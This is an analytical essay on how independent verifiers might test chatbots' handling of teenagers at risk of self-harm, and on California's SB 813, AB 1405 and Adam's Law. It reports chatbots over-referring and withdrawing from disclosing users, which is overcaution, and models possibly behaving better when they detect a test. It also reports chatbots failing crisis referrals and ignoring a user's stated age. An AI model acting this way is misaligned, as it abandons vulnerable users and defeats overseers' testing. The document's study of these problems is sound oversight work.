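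The age settings failed in a different way. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teenage settings. Adam Raine's parents allege a similar gap between what ChatGPT had in its memory and how it treated him. A test that used only accounts with accurate birth dates would miss this fault.

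The test conversations also have to be long. In November 2025, Common Sense Media published *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a report on tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions. It ran the tests with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab. The report found that the chatbots often gave appropriate answers to a single clear message. They did much worse in extended conversations, where the warning signs came out gradually and the chatbots failed to connect them.

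Longer conversations would be riskier even if a chatbot's safeguards never weakened. Suppose each reply has a 0.1 percent chance of being a serious failure, regardless of what happened on earlier turns. The chance of getting through 200 turns without a failure is 0.999 to the 200th power, or about 82 percent. About 18 percent of 200-turn conversations would therefore contain at least one failure, compared with about 1 percent of ten-turn conversations.

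Neither assumption is quite realistic. The figure for 200 turns would be higher if safeguards weaken during a conversation, and lower if failures are concentrated in a few conversations. Either way, we can learn little about heavy users from short tests. Transluce's 50,000 or so conversations contained about a million messages, an average of around 20 each, counting both sides. Adam's parents allege that he and ChatGPT exchanged far more than that in a day.

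In its own tests, OpenAI starts with a long conversation that already contains bad replies from earlier models, then measures what the new model does next. This reaches the difficult stage quickly, though the new model's own replies might never have led there. A verifier could use this method for most of its long tests and run the rest from the beginning.

### Scoring the replies

Clinicians can't read 50,000 conversations, so a second language model usually grades them, following rules that clinicians helped write. In VERA-MH, for example, the grader gives each conversation one of four ratings on each of five dimensions. Clinicians then need to score a sample themselves to measure how often the grader is wrong. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which also used simulated users and automated scores, included a validation study of this kind.

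Clinicians also disagree, so at least two should score each conversation in the sample, and the verifier should publish how often they agreed. The Youth AI Safety Institute had at least three experts review each of its mental health prompts but didn't calculate their agreement. Without that figure, an operator that failed could say a different panel would have passed it.

Even a good automated grader can overcount failures when they are rare. Suppose a verifier runs 10,000 conversations and the chatbot fails in 50 of them, or 0.5 percent. If the grader catches 90 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good conversations, it will flag 45 real failures and about 100 good conversations. More than two thirds of its flags are false alarms, and the apparent failure rate is about 1.45 percent, almost three times the true rate.

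With this grader, a chatbot that never failed would appear to fail 1 percent of the time. The verifier therefore shouldn't publish the raw score, or compare it with a pass mark of, say, 0.1 percent. Clinicians could read all 145 flagged conversations and remove the false alarms. The five missed failures are harder to find, because they are among roughly 9,855 conversations that the grader passed. On average, clinicians would have to read about 2,000 of those to find one.

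### Setting the pass mark

The Youth AI Safety Institute currently requires a chatbot to detect at least 95 percent of clear crisis disclosures. The institute reasons in *How we conduct AI risk assessments* that people don't always get this right either, but that vigilance matters more than precision when a miss can be fatal.

ChatGPT fell short of that mark before and after its teenage settings launched. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the Youth AI Safety Institute's 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service. The table shows the results for those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

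| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offered any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

On the prompts about suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT offered some resource 88 percent of the time in both periods, but the share that named a hotline fell from 88 to 77 percent. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk", even though ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide or self-harm in the tests. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported a similar pattern in research shared with TIME, in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

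Some of these changes are too small to mean much. If the testers ran each of the 201 prompts once in each period, chance alone could easily produce a fall from 77 to 74 percent, though probably not the ten-point fall in hotlines. The institute also acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two periods, so the new settings may not have caused the results to change.

A 95 percent pass mark is reasonable for a duty such as offering help, but far too low for the worst prohibited conduct. A chatbot that gave a suicidal teenager dangerous information in one conversation out of 20 should not get a certificate, and the obvious limit for that kind of failure is zero.

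A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If a chatbot fails in 0.1 percent of conversations, there is about a 5 percent chance that 3,000 independent conversations will show no failures. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate how high the true rate could be. After n trials without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that it is below about 3/n, which is 0.1 percent for 3,000 conversations.

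On OpenAI's figures, roughly 100,000 Americans may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If each had one such conversation, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 100 failures a week. To be confident that the number was below one a week, a verifier would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure, six times as many as Transluce ran for all 77 model versions together.

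The rule also assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. If 30 simulated teenagers have 100 conversations each, the 3,000 conversations aren't really independent. If the chatbot's failures depend mainly on what kind of teenager is writing, the effective sample may be closer to 30, and the chatbot could pass every test but still fail with almost 10 percent of the kinds of teenager that the simulated ones represent. The verifier would then learn more by adding simulated teenagers than by adding conversations with the same ones.

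The same caution applies to the 95 percent mark. If a chatbot meets its duty in 190 of 200 independent tests, or exactly 95 percent, its true rate could easily be lower. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is above the mark, the verifier should allow no more than four failures in the 200. A company might call that unfair, since a product slightly better than the mark would often fail. The verifier could reduce that risk by running more tests, but they would cost more.

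Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because statistics can't settle that. In the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), one of the researchers behind the 30-question study called for an independent third party that would make companies show how their products perform on agreed benchmarks. An IVO could measure that performance, but the government should choose the pass mark, because verifiers might be too lenient.

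### Retesting and watching real use

An update can improve one kind of chatbot behaviour while making another worse. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its new voice model, GPT-Live-1, scored 0.96 on difficult self-harm prompts, up from 0.89 for its predecessor. On emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.82. OpenAI also reported that an earlier text model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse on mental health than the version before it.

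The verifier should therefore retest whenever the company introduces a new model, changes the teenage settings or changes its rules on self-harm. A short automated test might be enough for a small change. Some prompts should stay the same so that the verifier can compare results over time, and the rest should be new.

A verifier shouldn't rely on the company's own scores. The main measure in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* is the share of replies that other language models judge to be free of content OpenAI's policies disallow. OpenAI could therefore raise the score by loosening the policies, without making the chatbot safer. A high score also doesn't show that the replies helped.

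These scores also don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use, as OpenAI itself warns. It chose the prompts because earlier models had handled them badly, and it runs the tests without the finished product's additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that this newer model applies age-appropriate limits more consistently. A verifier could check claims like this on teenage accounts.

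To learn how often failures reach teenagers, somebody has to monitor real conversations. These conversations are extremely private, and a teenager who thought outsiders were reading them might stop asking for help. The verifier could avoid reading them by writing the rules for detecting a failure, having the company run those rules on its own servers, and receiving only the totals. OpenAI and Anthropic sent Transluce anonymised patterns under a similar arrangement.

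The verifier would then need to check the company's totals. It could hold conversations from accounts that look like any other teenager's, without telling the company which ones, and see how many of the chatbot's failures in those conversations the company counts. The same accounts could test the alerts to parents, which matter because parents can't see a teenager's conversations by default, as OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains. The verifier could measure how many serious cases reach OpenAI's human reviewers and how long review takes.

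### How a good score can mislead

Companies may train their models to pass the verifier's tests. The Youth AI Safety Institute warns that a company can improve its score on a benchmark without removing the underlying harm. The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret, but a company would see them if it ran the tests itself, and it won't want to give the verifier a copy of its model.

In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) demonstrated a way round this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on unused prompts from an existing safety test, without showing Google the prompts or seeing the model's inner workings. Both sides approved the code in advance. The encrypted prompts and model then went into a secure area of Google's hardware, and only AVERI could decrypt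 and grade the answers.

If a verifier keeps its test secret, outsiders can't check it. Transluce instead published its transcripts, characters and scoring rules. A verifier could publish its scoring rules immediately but keep each set of questions secret until it stops using them.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real teenager. This is more likely when the simulated user seems unnatural or a new account opens with a crisis, so more realistic characters and older accounts should help. The best check is probably to compare the test with real use. If a chatbot fails far more often in real conversations than in similar test conversations, the verifier should distrust the test, whether the model detected it or the characters were poorly chosen.

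A strict test could also lead chatbots to abandon people. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) examined how a model responds to such signals. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes research in which OLMo, an openly available model, became more withdrawn as users revealed more about their risk. The evidence is narrow, since the study covered one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders in which a user could mention seven risk factors. But the conclusion that "withdrawal is also a failure" seems right, because a teenager who has just told someone for the first time may take a refusal as a reason not to try again.

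Too many referrals can also do harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the experts thought none of the prompts called for one. A teenager who sees the same message every time may stop reading it. A verifier should test for unnecessary refusals and referrals as well as dangerous replies, and set a limit for each.

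How long a chatbot should keep talking to someone in danger is less clear. In its 2025 tests, Common Sense Media wanted a rapid handover to human care and criticised follow-up questions that prolong a conversation. In 2026 its own institute criticised ChatGPT for rarely asking questions after the teenage settings arrived. Only 13 percent of its replies to prompts that warranted a crisis resource contained a question, down from virtually all. The two positions are compatible if the chatbot asks whether the teenager is safe now but doesn't ask questions merely to keep them talking. The scoring rules have to distinguish between these kinds of question, which an automated grader couldn't do by only counting question marks.

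The hardest objection to answer is that better scores may not mean fewer deaths. Common Sense Media says its assessment did not measure long-term effects on teenagers, whether the hotlines work, or whether teenagers follow the chatbot's advice. A teenager refused by one chatbot may also turn to another with weaker safeguards. Fathom also reported from its Paris workshop that evaluations tend to test for harms people already know how to measure.

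The case for the prohibitions is stronger than the case for some of the duties, because a chatbot that withholds dangerous information removes at least one source of it. Companies could improve the evidence for the duties through randomized tests. For example, a company could introduce a new crisis message to a randomly chosen half of its users first, and compare how many people in each group opened a chat with a crisis line. This would show whether the message led more people to seek help, though not how many lives it saved.

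## California's SB 813 and AB 1405: who may act as a verifier

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 lets a state agency designate IVOs. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors, meaning people or organisations that audit the controls, processes or systems an AI product needs to comply with state law. Neither law defines how safe a chatbot must be or requires companies to have their products checked. The "new audit requirements" mentioned in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) apply to the auditors and the agency that oversees them.

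### SB 813: how a body becomes an IVO

SB 813 creates a voluntary framework and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish application rules, criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The final text, which CalMatters publishes, sets no deadline for the agency to designate any IVOs.

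An applicant must show its qualifications and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. A body that wanted to verify how chatbots handle self-harm could submit its simulated teenage users, its scoring rules and its own pass mark. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of a system "in operation", employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The words "in operation" should help applicants who test the finished app and not just the underlying model.

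An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but an IVO that fails a chatbot may still lose the client the next year. The act therefore keeps client-pays, the arrangement in which the company being checked chooses and pays its verifier. Researchers have tested how much this arrangement matters among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

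The agency's suspension procedures must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence or integrity. The list omits a bad record of results, which Hadfield and Clark thought was the most important ground. If chatbots that an IVO had passed kept giving dangerous replies to teenagers, the agency could perhaps call that incompetence, but the act doesn't require the agency to collect the information that would reveal those replies.

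Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's standards and methods, any changes in its governance or funding relevant to its independence, and any changes to its application. The report doesn't have to name the companies assessed or give the number that failed, so parents might not learn from it whether their child's chatbot passed.

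The definitions are also hard to reconcile. The act defines an IVO as an AI auditor with particular expertise in assessing risk, and an AI auditor as someone who carries out controls audits. But under another clause, an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. The agency will have to decide whether a group like Transluce, which mainly runs behavioural tests, qualifies. A strict reading of the definition would favour accountancy and consulting firms over the groups that have done most of the public testing on self-harm.

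### AB 1405: the registry

The same agency must open an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law.

Registering involves no examination. Auditors give the agency their name and contact details, the California laws they audit under, any certifications they hold and a description of their services of up to 500 words. They also supply an operating procedure that lists the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency publishes all this with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors.

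The rules on conduct have more force. Auditors may not have a financial or business interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one. They may not check their own work, so a consultancy that wrote an operator's suicide protocol could not audit it. Anyone who had major responsibility for the audited matter at the company may not work on the audit until 12 months after leaving. Nobody may seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill extended that ban for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, auditors can start negotiating the day after the audit ends, which gives them a reason to be lenient with a company that might soon hire them.

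The auditor must give the company a report that lists its results, the evidence for them, each deficiency and, where appropriate, a suggested remedy. The report must also disclose anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's access. This disclosure would be useful for chatbots, because an auditor who read the policy on parental alerts but never saw an alert arrive would have to say so. The law doesn't require anybody to publish the report, so the company can keep it private.

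Staff of an auditing firm may report its violations to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, and the firm may not stop them or retaliate. This protection doesn't cover employees of the AI company, who might know that the auditor saw only what the company wanted it to see. Like anyone else, they can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, and can remove the auditor after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem.

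Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's requirements on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's existing rules. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

The agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The law lets the agency set registration fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors registered and split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accountancy firm could afford that, but a small nonprofit with expertise in adolescent suicide probably could not.

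The ban on unregistered audits could also catch people whom the Legislature presumably did not mean to stop. For example, an academic might test whether a companion chatbot's legally required suicide-prevention protocol works, without the operator's cooperation. This is arguably a covered audit, because it assesses a process that the product needs to comply with state law. The word "internal" in the definition suggests a narrower reading, under which only someone working from the company's own records must register. The agency could settle the question by regulation before 2029.

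### How the legal protection disappeared

SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. McNerney replaced its contents with a version of Fathom's proposal. The Attorney General would designate MROs, the earlier name for IVOs, for renewable three-year terms. An MRO's certificate would have given a developer an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the injured person proves everything alleged. If such a law had covered Adam Raine's death and OpenAI had held a certificate for GPT-4o, his parents could have lost their case regardless of what the transcripts showed.

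After the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected, McNerney changed the defence to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either, though IVOs would still have certified products and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short.

A Senate floor analysis lists TechNet, a technology industry association, and the California Chamber of Commerce among the opponents in January, as well as Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Children's Advocacy Institute. By July, the last three were no longer listed as opponents, and two groups concerned with children, Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction, had registered their support. The removal of the protective legal presumption probably explains part of the shift, but it can't explain all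 of it, because the three groups were still listed as opponents after it was removed.

The bill came closest to an outcome standard in the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered on 1 July 2026. Under that version, a state commission would have written two tiers of standards. A minimum compliance standard would have covered what state law already requires. An advanced safety standard, which IVOs would have specialised in applying, would have identified products that "substantially exceed" those requirements and achieve "demonstrable outcomes" for safety.

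When writing the advanced tier, the commission would have had to consider who a product affects and how likely and severe the harms are. For a companion chatbot, the first tier might have required the operator to have a working suicide protocol, and the second might have limited the failure rate in long conversations with simulated teenagers. The commission could also have run voluntary pilots to test whether its standards worked.

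That committee's amendments added the sentence about lawsuits that remains in the act. Later amendments removed the commission, both tiers and the pilots, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. They also changed the definition of a covered audit, which in an earlier draft concerned whether a system "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" under state law and now concerns internal controls, processes or systems. The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 31 votes to 7 and the final version by 37 to none, according to the bill's legislative record.

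| Version of SB 813 | Who sets the safety standard | What the approved body does | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The approved body | Certifies products | Affirmative defence |
| Later in 2025 | The approved body | Certifies products | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | The approved body, with a state commission reviewing and advising | Certifies products | No special effect |
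| July 2026 | A state commission, in two tiers | Assesses products against the advanced tier | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Final act | No one in particular | Assesses risks by methods it proposes | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### What an audit is worth in court

Under the final act, an audit that follows a standard "identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A jury could probably have heard about such an audit without this provision, so it mainly saves the two sides an argument over whether to admit the audit. It is also unclear which audits qualify, because the agency no longer has to issue its own standards and must only consider existing ones and convene working groups to help identify more.

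Unlike a presumption, the sentence favors neither party. An operator could show the jury a clean report as evidence of care, and a family could show it a report that warned of a fault the operator never fixed. If the audit fell under AB 1405, the report would list every deficiency the auditor found, and the auditor would have to keep it for at least 10 years.

A company's lawyers might therefore advise against a voluntary audit unless the company was confident of passing or ready to act on the findings. The companies that most need an audit would then be the least likely to buy one. A presumption would have made volunteering more attractive to them, but it would also have made it harder for families to win. Some critics of the presumption would say the outcome is still better without it, since a certificate from a lenient verifier could do more harm than no certificate. Whether they are right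 depends on how good the verifiers are, and a voluntary scheme that nobody joins won't provide any evidence of that.

The act also provides that failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. The word "solely" in that clause probably lets a family use the failure alongside other evidence.

### The arguments over the bill

Supporters mostly argued for features that the Legislature later removed. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, backed the July version because California would set the "desired public-interest outcomes" and qualified experts would verify whether products achieved them. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the standing commission, which could revise standards as the technology changed, without a new statute. Encode, an AI policy group, made its support conditional on the Legislature appointing some of the commissioners. McNerney agreed to this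 condition, but the Legislature later removed the commission from the bill.

Fathom, the bill's sponsor, argued in January that IVOs would adapt faster than fixed rules. It pointed to examples such as the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, and LEED, a rating system for green buildings. These examples show that private experts can write standards that businesses use. But American auditors all audit against the same accounting rules, so a company cannot choose an auditor with looser ones. The final act has no equivalent set of shared rules for IVOs.

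The California Chamber of Commerce thought that seven commissioners could not know enough to judge standards for medicine, banking, transport, education and every other field that uses AI. This was a fair objection, and it applies to self-harm, because the commission had no seat for a clinician. The act replaces the commission with working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency could also invite clinicians who treat suicidal teenagers, but the act doesn't require their inclusion.

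TechNet objected that California's idea of best practice would conflict with other states' ideas. The Business Software Alliance, another industry group, made a similar complaint, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while OpenAI supported both bills. The objection is weak against a voluntary scheme, because a company that dislikes California's version can ignore it. It would be stronger if several states made verification compulsory and one required a crisis message that another penalised as an unnecessary referral.

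TechNet's other complaint, in January, was that the framework "lacks clear incentives". This one has held up better, because the certificate has since been removed from the bill as well, so a company now has even less to gain.

The two sides also disagreed about whether there are any auditors to register. A coalition that included the Chamber and TechNet wrote of AB 1405 that the auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* reports the view that independent assessors already exist but have far too little money. Both views can be right, because groups such as Transluce can test chatbots well, but no professional body can discipline them for a careless test. AB 1405 addresses this lack of professional discipline.

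The best argument for passing two such modest laws is that they could make it easier for a later bill to require audits. California legislators had put independent audits into several earlier AI bills, including the 2025 bill that became the state's companion chatbot law, and then taken them out. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was uncertainty about who could do the audits and what rules would bind them. If so, a registry and a list of designated IVOs would reduce that uncertainty. The process is slow, though, so a law that required audits before 2029 would have to set its own rules for auditors.

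### How much of the IVO model is left

SB 813 keeps the licensing from Hadfield and Clark's model and allows verifiers to compete. It doesn't require the government to set the results verifiers must achieve, so the agency has little to judge them by.

Suppose two IVOs apply for designation. One requires a chatbot to offer a crisis resource in at least 95 percent of the test conversations that call for one, and the other requires only 70 percent. ChatGPT, which scored 74 percent in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests after its teenage settings launched, would fail with the first and pass with the second. The agency could refuse to designate the second IVO, but only by deciding that 70 percent was too low. It would then be setting an outcome standard after all, one application at a time and without the public debate a commission's standard would have had.

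SB 813 is closer to Ball's design, which also leaves the standards to private bodies, but it omits the legal protection Ball relied on to persuade companies to join. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told Fathom's briefing that companies respond quickly to incentives and could very probably meet a clear definition of safety. The act offers no such incentive and does not clearly define safety.

Other institutions could later give developers reasons to seek verification. An insurer could charge less to cover a verified chatbot, a school district could refuse to buy an unverified one, and the Legislature could require verification in a particular field. The obvious example is compulsory child safety audits for chatbots, which California has taken up in a separate law. On this view, SB 813 is a foundation for other rules, and it would be unfair to expect it to protect teenagers by itself.

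### The Center for Democracy and Technology's conditions

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, published its guidance, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), six days after Newsom signed the laws. CDT warns that a badly built assessment system can miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

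SB 813 and AB 1405 meet the three conditions unevenly. SB 813 does best on the third, now that the legal shield has been removed. It does less well on the second because nothing in it directs IVOs to address self-harm or any other particular harm, so they will probably work on whatever companies are willing to pay for. AB 1405 does worst on the first, because a controls audit can miss a chatbot whose safeguards fail two hours into a conversation.

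*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), an earlier CDT report, recommended a clear scope, independence, and disclosure of the methods used and the version tested. AB 1405 requires auditors to state their scope and the basis for their results, but only to the company, and it doesn't expressly require them to name the version. If a chatbot changes every few months, a report that omits the version could soon describe a product that teenagers no longer use.

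CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, or to predict how people will use a system. This difficulty supports California's decision to leave detailed assessment methods out of the statute. It is a weaker reason for leaving out the goal, because a legislature can forbid a chatbot to give a child information about suicide methods without knowing how best to test for compliance.

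### Connecticut, Virginia and Ohio

Virginia, with a study, Connecticut, with a pilot (SB 5), and Ohio, with a bill (HB 628), have also taken up the idea, but none has gone as far as California in setting up a permanent system. HB 628 was still a proposal when TechNet, arguing against SB 813, cited it and SB 5 as evidence of a growing patchwork. TechNet said that each state had made different assumptions.

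States may learn more about teenage self-harm from a pilot in the next two years than from California's act, since California need not publish even its application rules until 2028. A state could recruit two or three verifiers and a few chatbot operators, have every verifier test the same products, and compare the verdicts. If the verifiers disagreed about which chatbots were safe, the state would know it needed a common standard before licensing anyone. It would also learn that market advantage alone is too small a reward if no operator volunteered.

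## Adam's Law: compulsory child safety audits of chatbots

On 10 September 2026, a day after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, Newsom signed SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It makes child safety audits compulsory for many companion chatbots. LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) lists it among 13 bills he signed that day. Operators that let under-18s use their chatbots have a long list of duties, and the larger ones must also hire an outside auditor to check that they comply. The auditor is entitled to read the operator's documents but not to test the chatbot.

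### What operators must do

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, California's first law on the subject. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide to the act, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

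An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An app will usually get the user's age bracket from the phone's operating system, which must collect the user's age during setup and share the bracket. An operator that keeps children out avoids nearly all the other duties, including the audit. Character.AI, which has barred under-18s from open-ended conversation, might avoid most of the law this way.

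From 1 July 2027, when most duties begin, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment includes foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm. It must summarise the results of any tests and describe the methods, and an operator that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why. The operator must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found. It publishes a general child safety policy but can keep the assessment private.

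The operator also needs a written crisis protocol that refers children to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent who has linked accounts with the child, give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline, or both. It can therefore comply without telling a parent. The June version of the bill would have made alerts to linked parents within 12 hours the default, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final text has an exception for alerts that would put a child at risk of serious harm, so concern about dangerous parents can't fully explain why alerts became optional.

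The chatbot's default settings must turn off memory of earlier conversations and push notifications, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can reopen and continue an old conversation. An operator can also leave memory on for them if it effectively guards against the gradual weakening of its safety measures.

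The law then lists 14 kinds of behaviour that the operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. They include encouraging self-harm or suicidal thoughts, discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to an appropriate adult, and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. One bad reply is not necessarily a violation, because the duty is to take reasonable measures. The law sets no failure rate for judging whether the measures were good enough, so it falls short of an outcome standard.

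If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This would help a family find out what happened, or sue.

Adam's Law repeals SB 243's rules for users known to be minors, which require a disclosure that the chatbot is AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit content. The repeal has no delayed start, so these rules should lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before most of their replacements begin. SB 243's suicide protocol, which covers users of all ages, stays in force.

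### The audit

The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before an operator first releases a chatbot to the public if that is later. Operators could therefore be subject to the new duties for 18 months before any outsider checks whether they comply. After the first audit, others are due every two years.

After its first audit, an operator also needs a new one before making any substantial modification that its own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children. This leaves a lot to the operator's judgement. A company that told its chatbot to stay in conversations about self-harm, as OpenAI allegedly did in 2024, could sincerely believe that the change made the chatbot safer, and would then need no audit until the next regular one.

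Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year do not need an audit before 2032, though they must meet all the law's other requirements. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, had complained that audits would burden small companies disproportionately. But a small company can have many teenage users, and the exemption probably covers many of the firms that make only companion apps.

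The auditor is allowed to see "all documentation reasonably necessary". The operator can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The act doesn't guarantee the auditor test accounts, early access to a new model or interviews with staff. The report must describe the operator's policies, its measures against each risk, the testing behind those measures, any material departure from the law, and whether senior staff are responsible for compliance. This is a controls audit. The act defines a child safety audit in almost the same words that AB 1405 uses to define a covered AI audit.

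The operator receives the full report. Within 30 business days, it must send the Attorney General a summary that one of its officers confirms is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days, it must post a "high-level summary" of the results on its website. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause", with reasonable redactions. The Attorney General must keep the report confidential but can use it for enforcement.

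The operator therefore writes both summaries, and the Attorney General needs a reason to ask for the report they summarise. That reason could come from a source other than the summaries, such as the public complaints system that the Attorney General must set up by 1 January 2028. A parent comparing two chatbots would have only the website summaries, which need not follow a common format or give any test results.

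Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. It is less clear how a court would count the children affected by a missing audit, since an audit protects children only indirectly.

Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting for them, can sue for damages and legal costs, but only for breaches of certain duties, including the crisis protocol, the default settings and the measures against harmful behaviour. The act doesn't let them sue an operator for skipping its audit or risk assessment. It leaves other remedies in place, so a family could still bring negligence and product claims like the Raines'. A clean audit doesn't give the operator a presumption of due care or any other special protection.

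### Two versions of the audit section

The act contains two versions of its audit section. The longer one applies only if AB 1405 has not taken effect by 1 January 2027; otherwise the shorter one does. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, and the final text of AB 1405 on CalMatters has no clause that delays it. AB 1405 should be in effect on 1 January 2027, even though registration becomes compulsory only two years later, so the shorter version should apply.

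The shorter version leaves out most of the rules about the auditor, presumably because AB 1405 has its own.

| Rule | Longer version (should lapse) | Shorter version (should apply) | AB 1405 (registered auditors only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Detailed rules | Only the word "independent" | Detailed rules |
| Competence | Required | No rule | Required |
| Pay that depends on the result | Banned | No rule | No express ban |
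| Conflicts of interest | Report must list them | No rule | Bans serious conflicts |
| Audit methods | Report must describe them | No rule | Report must give scope, evidence and limitations |
| Signature | Lead auditor, under penalty of perjury | No rule | Auditor signs, with no mention of perjury |

The official digest at the top of the act still mentions the perjury clause, so someone who read only the digest would think auditors had to swear to their results.

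AB 1405 fills most of these gaps, but only for registered auditors, and nobody has to register before 1 January 2029. The first audits are due the same day, so an operator that meets the deadline will normally have finished its audit while registration was still optional. The operator could hire an unregistered firm that had helped write its crisis protocol, or offer an unregistered firm a bonus for a clean report. A court might well decide that such a firm was not "independent", but the detailed rules that would have settled this are in the version that lapses.

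The law sets only a deadline for opening the registry, so the state agency could open it early, but it couldn't make anyone join. If an operator completed its first audit in December 2028 and made no changes that increased risk, its next audit would be due in December 2030. Compulsory registration might therefore not affect its audits until more than four years after Newsom signed the law.

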